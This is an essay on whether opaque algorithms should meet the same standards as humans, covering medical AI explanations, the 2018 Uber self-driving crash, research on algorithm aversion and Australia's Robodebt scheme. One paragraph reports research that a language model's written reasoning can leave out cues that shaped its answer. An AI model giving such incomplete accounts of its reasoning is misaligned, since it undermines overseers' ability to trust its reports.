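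They add that we seldom want to know what happened inside someone's brain. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish explanations by whether they cite a thing's physical make-up, its design, or its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends need to know only that, not what her neurons were doing. Programs can offer something similar by reporting how much each factor counted, or what would have changed the result. An insurer's program might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night.

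Hill's conclusion is broader than the position Zerilli and colleagues defend. They support a legal right to an explanation, and they want strict checks on both people and machines when the stakes are high. They also accept that a double standard would probably be justified if programs became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. But they oppose demanding to see a program's inner workings when nobody can see a doctor's, and that objection could hold even if Hill's version of the argument fails.

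### Whether programs can give reasons as doctors do

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for algorithms, and one of their arguments challenges premise 1. A driver can understand that night driving raised her insurance premium, but a program that reads images may rely on a mathematical combination of pixel values that doesn't match anything a person would recognise. Other software can translate this into ordinary words, but only approximately, and nobody can check whether the translation is faithful. If so, we can't get from some programs even the modest reasons we accept from doctors.

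This is a good objection to premise 1 if the premise is a claim about every opaque program. It is less decisive if the premise compares programs with doctors, because the radiologist who can't say what is wrong with the shadow is in much the same position as the program.

Doctors do have one advantage, because people who give reasons often hold themselves to those reasons afterwards. A doctor who tells a patient that she isn't ordering a biopsy because the lump hasn't grown has committed herself to reconsidering if it does, and the patient can remind her. Software that puts another program's score into words doesn't constrain what that program does next. But the doctor's advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since how often doctors keep to their stated reasons is an empirical question.

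Language models have made premise 1 more plausible than it was in 2018. *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (Zohny 2025) discusses AMIE, a Google system that writes out its reasoning step by step and cites clinical guidelines. In a blinded comparison over three visits, reviewers judged that 89 to 93% of its treatment recommendations followed the guidelines, compared with 75 to 81% of those from primary care physicians. The patients were simulated, so the results might differ in real consultations.

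Zohny also cites research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that a model's written reasoning can leave out cues that influenced its answer. Zohny therefore gives more weight to the cited guidelines, which a doctor can look up. This seems right, because a false account of how a model reached a diagnosis may still contain good evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Similarly, when a doctor starts with a hunch and confirms it with a blood test, the hunch doesn't make the test less convincing.

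### Why equal opacity may not justify equal standards

Hill attacks premise 2, arguing that two decision makers can be equally opaque even though one's hidden processes are more dangerous. Human reasoning is fairly stable and similar across people, so we know roughly what to expect from it, whereas programs vary widely and change quickly. Hill's main example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. In a milder example, a program in the mock radiology examination reported a fracture in a child's normal shoulder, a mistake that few supervisors would think to guard against in a trained doctor.

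Hill's objection succeeds against premise 2 as he states it. If a program is as hard to understand as a doctor but makes less predictable mistakes, we have more reason to investigate it. He concludes that programs need more transparency, but the danger he describes could also be a reason for more testing. If the program in MASAI had led radiologists to miss many more cancers, the trial would probably have revealed it, whatever the cause. Hill says the difference between people and AI might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, which changed slowly and which people had observed for a long time. A mammography program with a long record partly meets this condition while its version stays fixed, but less so after each major update.

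Testing reveals only the errors that researchers think to measure. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and a test of those predictions would have found nothing wrong. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. To see the problem, the researchers had to know what the program was predicting and ask whether cost was a fair measure of need.

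Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument also concerns premise 2. In 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push its nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would not have helped them. Software is far easier to inspect and change than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what it does and should, by default, make it more transparent.

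This is persuasive as a demand on behalf of investigators and regulators, but a patient with a doubtful scan has little use for a diagram of the software. The argument also doesn't show that a hospital should replace an accurate program with a less accurate one that engineers can inspect, since Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that serious enough drawbacks can override their default. If a hospital gave up a more accurate program because nobody could fully explain it, doctors might miss tumours in some women that the program would have found.

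Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that machines need more scrutiny because nobody can punish them. They reply that we threaten people with punishment to counteract bad motives, which machines don't have. But the companies that sell the machines do, and a developer may profit from keeping quiet about a weakness in its software. This justifies giving regulators access to the software, even though they can't have similar access to a doctor's mind.

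### What doctors and patients do with an explanation

Some arguments for explainable programs don't depend on whether human reasoning is also opaque. According to *Critical Engagement* (2025), doctors who understand how a program reached its recommendation can test their own judgement against it and improve their practice.

Doctors seem to need some help in using good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an early language model from OpenAI, scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%. This is a single trial of an old model, but it suggests that doctors can have access to much better answers and make little use of them. It also raises a concern for *Critical Engagement*, because GPT-4 can give reasons in plain language and the doctors still gained almost nothing.

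There is some evidence that relying on a program can also weaken doctors' skills. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After AI became routine, the share of unassisted examinations that found one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but if the effect is real, hospitals that adopt a program may gradually lower the human standard they judge it against.

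What patients need from an explanation depends on the decision. A scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, and a woman at a screening clinic may reasonably care more about accuracy than about reasons. But if she is deciding whether to have chemotherapy, which might give her a few more months but leave her unable to enjoy food, the right decision depends partly on what she values, so she needs reasons she can weigh for herself. Reasons also let her correct mistakes, for example by pointing out that a suspicious shadow is a scar from an old operation.

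The parity argument's third premise, that a missing explanation never counts strongly enough against a machine, is therefore much less plausible for treatment than for screening. Even in treatment, though, it is often enough if the doctor who uses the program can give the reasons.

### When a less accurate program may be better

Mainz and colleagues argue that a less accurate program can be acceptable if it is cheaper or faster than the best clinician reasonably available. They cite a study estimating that automated eye screening for people with diabetes could save Singapore about $15 million a year by 2050. But that study found no loss of accuracy, so it doesn't show that hospitals need to give up accuracy to save money. They also cite a review of bone, joint and muscle imaging in which programs did worse than clinicians in only 3.8% of studies, and by about 5% on average. If those results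 are typical, few hospitals will have to choose between accuracy and savings.

When hospitals have to choose, it matters who gains and who loses. Suppose a hospital uses a cheap program that is slightly worse at diagnosing stomach cancer and spends the savings on better care for broken ankles. Because far more people break an ankle, the total benefit could exceed the total loss. Someone who simply adds up benefits would approve, but many philosophers would object that a few people suffer a grave loss so that many can gain slightly. Mainz and colleagues don't take sides, but they note that both views allow a hospital to accept more errors with a mild disease to treat a severe one better. This limit is sensible but hard to enforce, since money saved in one department usually goes into the general budget.

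The argument from speed is stronger, because the patients who bear the extra errors are also the ones who benefit from the earlier diagnosis. Mainz and colleagues think speed can matter more than accuracy when delay does great harm and unnecessary treatment does comparatively little. Their example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which each hour of delay raises the risk of death by about 8%. A program called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it becomes apparent to doctors.

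Imagine 100 patients with sepsis. Doctors recognise 90 of them, but 10 of the 90 die because the diagnosis comes too late, and 5 of the 10 missed patients die as well. A program recognises only 80, but early enough to save them all. If half of its 20 missed patients die, there are 10 deaths instead of 15. Even if every missed patient died, the program would do no worse than the doctors, with 20 deaths each. (In the original example the program also raises false alarms, which is impossible if all 100 patients have sepsis, but the corrected version supports the same conclusion.)

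Real programs may perform much worse than this one. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers tested a sepsis program already in use, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. False alarms also lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which are fairly safe for each patient but breed resistant bacteria that harm others.

### Patients who would otherwise go unseen

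A cheap, fast program can also diagnose more patients. Suppose a doctor who is 95% accurate diagnoses 10,000 patients, getting 9,500 right and 500 wrong. A program that is 93% accurate diagnoses 20,000, getting 18,600 right and 1,400 wrong. The program produces 9,100 more correct diagnoses and 900 more errors. Whether that is better depends on what would have happened to the other 10,000 patients without the program.

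Suppose that 10% of patients have a treatable disease, and that the doctor and the program are each as accurate with ill patients as with healthy ones. If equally good doctors would otherwise have seen the program's 20,000 patients, they would have made 1,000 errors, so the program adds 400. If nobody would have seen those patients, every ill person among them would have gone undiagnosed.

| Who sees the 20,000 patients | Ill people diagnosed | Ill people not diagnosed | False alarms |
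|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor sees half, nobody sees the rest | 950 | 1,050 | 450 |
| Program sees everyone | 1,860 | 140 | 1,260 |
| Doctor sees half, program sees the rest | 1,880 | 120 | 1,080 |
| Doctors see everyone | 1,900 | 100 | 900 |

Using the program for everyone diagnoses 910 more ill people than leaving half of the patients unseen, but it also causes 810 more false alarms. Among the doctor's own 10,000 patients, missed illnesses rise from 50 to 70. The limit on trading harms doesn't rule this out, because those who gain have the same disease as those who lose.

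However, the hospital could avoid those 20 extra misses by keeping the doctor for the first group and using the program only for the second. The hospital therefore has a good reason to use a less accurate program on patients who would otherwise go unseen, but to take the doctor away from patients who already have one, it would need a further reason, such as a more urgent use for the doctor's time.

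The balance also depends on how common the disease is. If only 1% of patients had it, using the program for everyone would add 91 diagnoses and 891 false alarms, or almost ten false alarms for each extra diagnosis. That might be acceptable if a false alarm led to a second scan, but not if it led to surgery.

Shortages of doctors are common enough that this question arises in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reports that screening programmes are short of radiologists and that workloads are expected to grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. For diabetic eye disease, Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people in which a program working without a specialist detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease. A clinic with no eye specialist could reasonably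 use the program even if a specialist would do better.

A shortage doesn't always require less accurate diagnosis, though. The MASAI trial found a 44% cut in reading workload with no loss of accuracy. With that cut, the same radiologists could read about 79% more mammograms in the same time, if reading time is all that limits them.

A health service can also create its own shortage. If it cut its radiology staff until half its patients went unseen, almost any program would do better than the human "reasonably available". Mainz and colleagues' comparison is therefore fair only if it includes the doctors the service could and should have employed. A poor country with few eye specialists can fairly compare a program with no examination at all, but a rich country that has chosen not to train or keep enough specialists has a much weaker claim to do so.

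## The 2018 Uber crash and how people blame machines and humans

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the woman in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. A person in that seat may have nothing to do for hours except watch for a mistake, whereas a radiologist who works with a program still has a scan to read. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, which fits poorly with the view that people always judge the machine more harshly.

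### What the software detected

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, was approaching at about 44 miles an hour.

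| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
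| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the way; planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors worked, but each time the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's location history. Without that history, it could not determine that the object was moving steadily across the road. It also did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

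Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't warn the operator that the pause had begun. If braking within Uber's set limits could no longer prevent a crash after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

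A rough calculation shows how much this mattered:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. At the maximum braking that police measured on that road, it would have needed about 68 feet to stop. The five-foot margin might not have been enough, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, but full braking would at least have brought the speed far below the 39 miles an hour at which the car hit Herzberg.

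The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's driving system was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

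### The operator, the company and the prosecutors

Records from a streaming service show that a television show was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers later gave a different account, in which the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and Vasquez was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. She was not watching the road on either account, but whether she was watching television or reading messages from her employer makes some difference to how much she is to blame.

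The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed contributing causes, including Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and several failings at Uber.

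About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. In less than a year, even these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager.

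Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another Arizona county to decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The letter gives no reasons, so we can't tell from it whether she thought Uber had behaved properly or only that its conduct was not a crime.

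Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

### Moral crumple zones

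In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish gave that name to cases in which people wrongly place responsibility on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, a network of ethnographers working in industry, protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. *This morning’s Observer column* applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the driver of the Uber car. The philosopher David Danks similarly warned in 2026 that people may become scapegoats for the errors of AI systems.

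Vasquez fits the term only in part. She had a working brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, so she had control over whether the car hit Herzberg. But she could not control the arrangement that made one tired, bored or careless moment so dangerous. Uber, but not Vasquez, could have put a second person in the car, switched the Volvo's braking back on and made the software warn her sooner.

The arrangement also relied on human monitoring, which deteriorates when a system seldom fails. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and the NTSB points out that it gets worse as the system improves. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She responded well to that alarm, but the one before the fatal impact sounded only a fifth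 of a second ahead.

The NTSB's descriptions of the operator's conduct are in some tension. It calls a 26-second look at the console earlier in the trip a clear example of deliberate distraction, but it calls her distraction before the crash a typical effect of complacency. Both could be true. A person whose attention drifts after an hour of uneventful monitoring has a better excuse than one who starts a television show before setting off. But an employer can foresee both, and Uber had already caught operators with their phones.

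Blaming one party more doesn't require blaming another less. Suppose a swimming pool needs two lifeguards, but the owner hires only one, knowing that his lifeguards often watch television. If a child drowns while the lifeguard is watching a film, the owner's fault doesn't reduce the lifeguard's, and neither can use the other's fault as a complete defence. Similarly, Vasquez could deserve her conviction even if Uber deserved one too. If there was an injustice in the Tempe case, it was mainly that Uber wasn't criminally charged.

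Elish's concept also implies that a company has less reason to fix its system if it can pass the blame to its operator. Yet Uber changed a great deal after the crash, though nobody had convicted it of anything. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, then returned with two operators in each car, live monitoring of their attention, the Volvo's braking switched on and the one-second pause removed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. The changes showed that Uber could solve the technical problems that had led it to switch off the Volvo's braking. Public attention and an official investigation evidently put some of the pressure on Uber that a prosecution might have.

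### Whom people blame when both make a mistake

Experiments suggest that the outcome in Tempe reflects a broader tendency in how people assign blame, not just the judgment of Arizona's prosecutors. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which people assigned blame for imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In each car, one driver drove and a second could override the first. Either could be a person or a machine.

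In some of the stories, the first driver was on a safe course and the second steered the car into the pedestrian, so only the second made a mistake. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver made the mistake, human or machine. In other stories, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both made a mistake. When a person and a machine shared control in these stories, participants blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash has this structure, with the software as the first driver and Vasquez as the second.

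Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could therefore be a mistake. This is plausible, but their stories are much simpler than real cases. They leave out details such as an operator streaming a television show, or a company removing the second operator to run more cars. *Robophobia*, by the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods, also describes contrary evidence from a survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to self-driving cars than to human-driven ones for identical conduct, and awarded more money to the self-driving cars' victims. But it also mentions evidence that some people blame a self-driving car less than a human driver for the same crash.

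Part of the explanation may be that people judge humans and machines by different rules. César Hidalgo and his team ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same events, attributed either to a person or to a machine, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave or a warning system failing to alert a town to a tsunami. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each event seemed. In a statistical model of their answers that Hidalgo describes in Scientific American, wrongness rose almost entirely with harm for machines, but depended on harm multiplied by intention for people.

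The multiplication matters, as a simplified version with invented numbers shows. Let all three ratings run from 0 to 10:

wrongness of a person's act = harm × intention / 10

wrongness of a machine's act = 0.6 × harm

If the harm is 8, the machine scores 4.8 regardless of intention. A person who did the same thing by accident, with an intention of 1, scores 0.8, while one who did it on purpose, with an intention of 9, scores 7.2. With these numbers, people are harsher on the machine when intention is below 6 and harsher on the person when it is above 6. Hidalgo found that the machine did not come out worse by about the same amount in every case, as it would if people were simply prejudiced in favour of their own kind.

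This helps explain much of the disagreement. Studies of accidents will tend to find harsher judgements of machines, and studies of apparently deliberate wrongs may find the opposite. This explanation doesn't fit the results of Awad and colleagues very well, since neither driver in their stories meant to kill anyone. Perhaps people separately expect a human supervisor to catch the machine's mistakes.

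### Losing trust in an algorithm

The classic experiments on algorithm aversion tested whether people rely on a machine, not whether they blame it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five studies. In most of them, participants and a statistical model both forecast business students' performance from their applications. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts, including its errors, and others did not. Everyone then chose whether to earn money from the model's forecasts or a person's, often their own.

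People who had watched the model were much less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Watching a person make larger errors reduced confidence in that person comparatively little. A sizeable minority still chose the model, so Woods overstates the effect in writing that people who see an algorithm err lose faith in it almost completely.

One explanation Woods discusses is that people are gambling on a perfect answer. Suppose a model is always wrong by 5 points, while a person is exactly right a fifth of the time and wrong by 10 points otherwise. The person's average error is 8 points, which is worse than the model's, but only the person is ever exactly right. Woods calls this kind of gambling human but not sensible, though whether it is sensible depends on the stakes. If a prize goes only to exact answers, the person is the better choice. But if the question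 is the dose of a dangerous drug, an error of 10 points could be fatal, and nobody should take the gamble.

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had people make an estimate, receive advice and then revise the estimate. In one experiment, about 200 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All of them received the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

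weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 160 and settles on 155 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, participants gave advice a weight of about 0.45 when it came from the algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. This preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between it and their own judgement. Experienced forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate.

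The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most were comparing it with other people's advice rather than their own opinion. *AI Aversion or AI Appreciation?*, a 2025 review by Xin Qin and colleagues, combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for the decision to be personal. The preference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. When either condition was missing, they preferred the human by about half a standard deviation.

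Aversion to machines should therefore not be treated as the norm. According to the NTSB, Vasquez relied on the car too much. Most Americans say they are afraid of self-driving cars, but even drivers who share that fear can stop watching the road after a few uneventful trips in one.

### From one machine to all of them

After an accident, people also have to decide how much to infer from it about other machines. In one experiment, researchers told 720 participants about a chatbot or a human assistant that either had or had not behaved immorally. Immoral behaviour lowered participants' opinion of the individual and of the whole group, whether that was all chatbots or all human assistants, with no significant difference between chatbots and humans. In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the wrongdoer a name and described it simply as "an AI" or "a human". This time,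 participants thought worse of other AIs but not of other humans. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, and call the result a double standard.

People are right to hold a named human's misconduct against that human alone, since other humans don't share the wrongdoer's mind or past. Whether one machine's error should count against others depends on whether they run the same software. It was reasonable to distrust Uber's whole test fleet, as with Waymo's school-bus violations, because every car in it ran the same software. The crash was much weaker evidence about Waymo's cars, which ran different software. If people in the second experiment made an error, it was spreading their suspicion too widely across AI systems, and a person who knows nothing about how the systems differ may not be able to do much better.

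The same distinction applies to Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting model. Even a model that is right more often than people will occasionally make a bad forecast, and that is no reason to drop it. The Tempe crash, by contrast, revealed a specific fault that would have remained until somebody corrected it.

### Whether distrust of machines costs lives

Although the criminal blame in Tempe fell on a person, Arizona lost patience with the machine. Eight days after the crash, the governor suspended Uber's testing. Woods contrasts this with the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers in Arizona in 2018, which prompted no such announcement. He thinks the contrast is typical of a bias against machines, and that the bias kills people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

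1. In many tasks, machines already do less harm than the people they could replace.
2. People often reject those machines anyway, or demand something close to perfection from them.
3. The rejected machines would have prevented some of the harm that people go on to cause.
4. The usual explanations for rejecting them, such as fear of the unknown, a wish for control, disgust and overconfidence in human judgement, do not justify that harm.
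5. Therefore, people should accept more risk from machines than they do now.

Woods adds that bias seldom harms only the person who holds it. He imagines a man called Alfred who takes his child to a less accurate human doctor, drives himself to work although a machine would drive more safely, and ignores the bank's software when he approves loans. His preferences harm the child, other road users, and the bank's customers and owners. Woods would let patients choose a worse surgeon for themselves, but he would not apply the same reasoning to who drives on public roads.

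The step from 3 to 5 is persuasive where there is good evidence for premise 1, as there now is for Waymo's injury crashes. Woods's own evidence on cars was weaker. He relied on Tesla's claim of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance system on, compared with one per 492,000 miles nationally. But people use such systems mostly on fast main roads, which have fewer crashes per mile, and a human driver was supervising.

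Tempe is an even worse example for him. He repeats an early police claim that no driver could have avoided the crash, which the NTSB's findings contradict. He also cites a count of 1,010 deaths, but comparing safety requires a rate. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if it had also driven ten times that distance elsewhere, at the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles we would expect roughly 0.07 deaths, which means about a 7% chance of any death. One death cannot establish how dangerous the cars were, but it was hardly evidence that they were safer than human drivers. It was not obviously irrational for a governor to stop the tests until someone had found the cause.

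Premise 4 is also less secure than Woods suggests, because he concedes that there are several good reasons for wariness. A machine can reduce deaths overall but increase them for one group, particularly one that has suffered from earlier experiments. The companies that sell machines have a financial interest in making people depend on them. And people sometimes trust machines too much. Woods thinks these reasons aren't enough to justify society's general hostility to machines. He may be right, but they do support particular demands, such as that companies publish their crash data or show results for each group. Someone who makes those demands may look averse to machines in a survey without being biased.

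Woods goes further and says that it can be right to use a machine that is worse than people if it will soon be much better. Suppose people doing a task cause 100 deaths a year, and a machine would cause 120 a year for two years and 50 a year after that. Early use would cause 40 extra deaths, and the improved machine would prevent that many in less than ten months. If the improvement took ten years, early use would cause 200 extra deaths, and it would take another four years to prevent as many.

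The calculation assumes that the machine improves only if the public is exposed to it. That was false in an important respect in Tempe, because Uber's operators regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks. Its engineers could have taught the software to expect them and tested the change in simulation without waiting for a death. The people who would die in the early years are also different from those who would be saved later, and they may reasonably ask why the company did not learn the same lesson more slowly on a closed track.

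### Why experiments can't say who is right

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants earned more money for better forecasts, so those who chose the worse forecaster made a mistake by their own standards. But when participants in experiments on blame blame the human driver more than the car, researchers can establish only that people treat the two differently, because there is no correct division of blame to compare their answers with.

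Calling the difference a bias requires a moral premise, for instance that equal mistakes deserve equal blame whoever makes them. That premise is hard to apply here because it is unclear what blaming a car means. A participant who says that a machine acted very wrongly may be expressing anger at its manufacturer, or may only mean that the result was terrible. A machine also has no intentions of the ordinary kind, so a person who ignores intention when judging one could be applying a sensible rule to an unusual case.

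Experiments can still undermine a moral judgement by showing what it depends on. Researchers could describe the Tempe crash to two groups and tell only one of them that Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. If that group blamed Vasquez much less, we would know that the other group's verdict depended partly on not knowing about the brakes, though we would still have to decide how much less blame she deserved.

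## Robodebt and the scale of a single programmed mistake

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a faulty rule to demand welfare repayments from about 433,000 people. The government kept using the rule for almost three years after newspapers had reported the mistakes, whereas Uber's engineers corrected their software after one fatal crash. Robodebt bears on the second premise of the parity argument, that errors made one at a time and errors made all at once are equally bad if the total harm is the same.

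### How the scheme invented income

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings recipients declared with the annual earnings employers reported to the tax office. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, of how the department used to handle mismatches. An officer looked at the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for payment details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year.

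Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch online. If she didn't reply, or couldn't show when she had earned the money, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole financial year. If the resulting income for any fortnight was too high for the benefit she had received, the program recorded a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

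Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so the program calculates:

assumed income = A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Assumed income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
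| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The program has attributed A$13,000 of income to the period when she had none. Suppose, for simplicity, that her benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. The program would then calculate that she was overpaid A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,525, or about A$6,078 with the penalty, when she actually owes nothing. The program also attributes too little income to the months when she was working, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she claimed no benefits then.

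The annual income total is correct, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. The website asked recipients to confirm that total. A woman who truthfully confirmed it received no warning that the program would average it and might bill her. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, notes that averaging is particularly unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

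The government could reach the savings it predicted from recovering overpayments only if staff did very little of the work. The department left the compliance section's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that the program would average most people's earnings. By late January 2017, the program had raised debts based on averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

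### Warnings and redress

Officials had many chances to stop. The Royal Commission's overview records these warnings, among others:

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said that no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Charities and the press reported false debts, hardship and a suicide | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
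| During the scheme | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases but neither appealed nor stopped averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors found no legal basis for a debt that a recipient was challenging in court | The department recalculated her debt as zero, which avoided a ruling, and sought further advice |
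| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without other evidence | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

The Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, about A$4,100 per person. The government recovered about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people. He added that there are many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

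The government cancelled the debts, refunded what people had paid and agreed to a settlement of A$112 million, which the court approved in 2021. In June 2026 Beach set aside that settlement with both sides' consent and approved a further A$475 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, they will receive an average of about A$3,500 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

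The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Most of this is debt that the government should never have claimed, and compensation for the harm is a much smaller part. The total still exceeds the A$1.7 billion that the government had expected to save over five years from the package of welfare measures that included Robodebt.

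### What correlation changes

Suppose a program or a group of officials makes n decisions, each with a probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors tend to occur together.

The correlation r measures how strongly any two errors go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if either all the decisions are wrong or none are. A single decision has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the n separate variances, plus a covariance of rp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of decisions:

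variance = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p)

= np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it indicates how far the number of errors typically strays from the average. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
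| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
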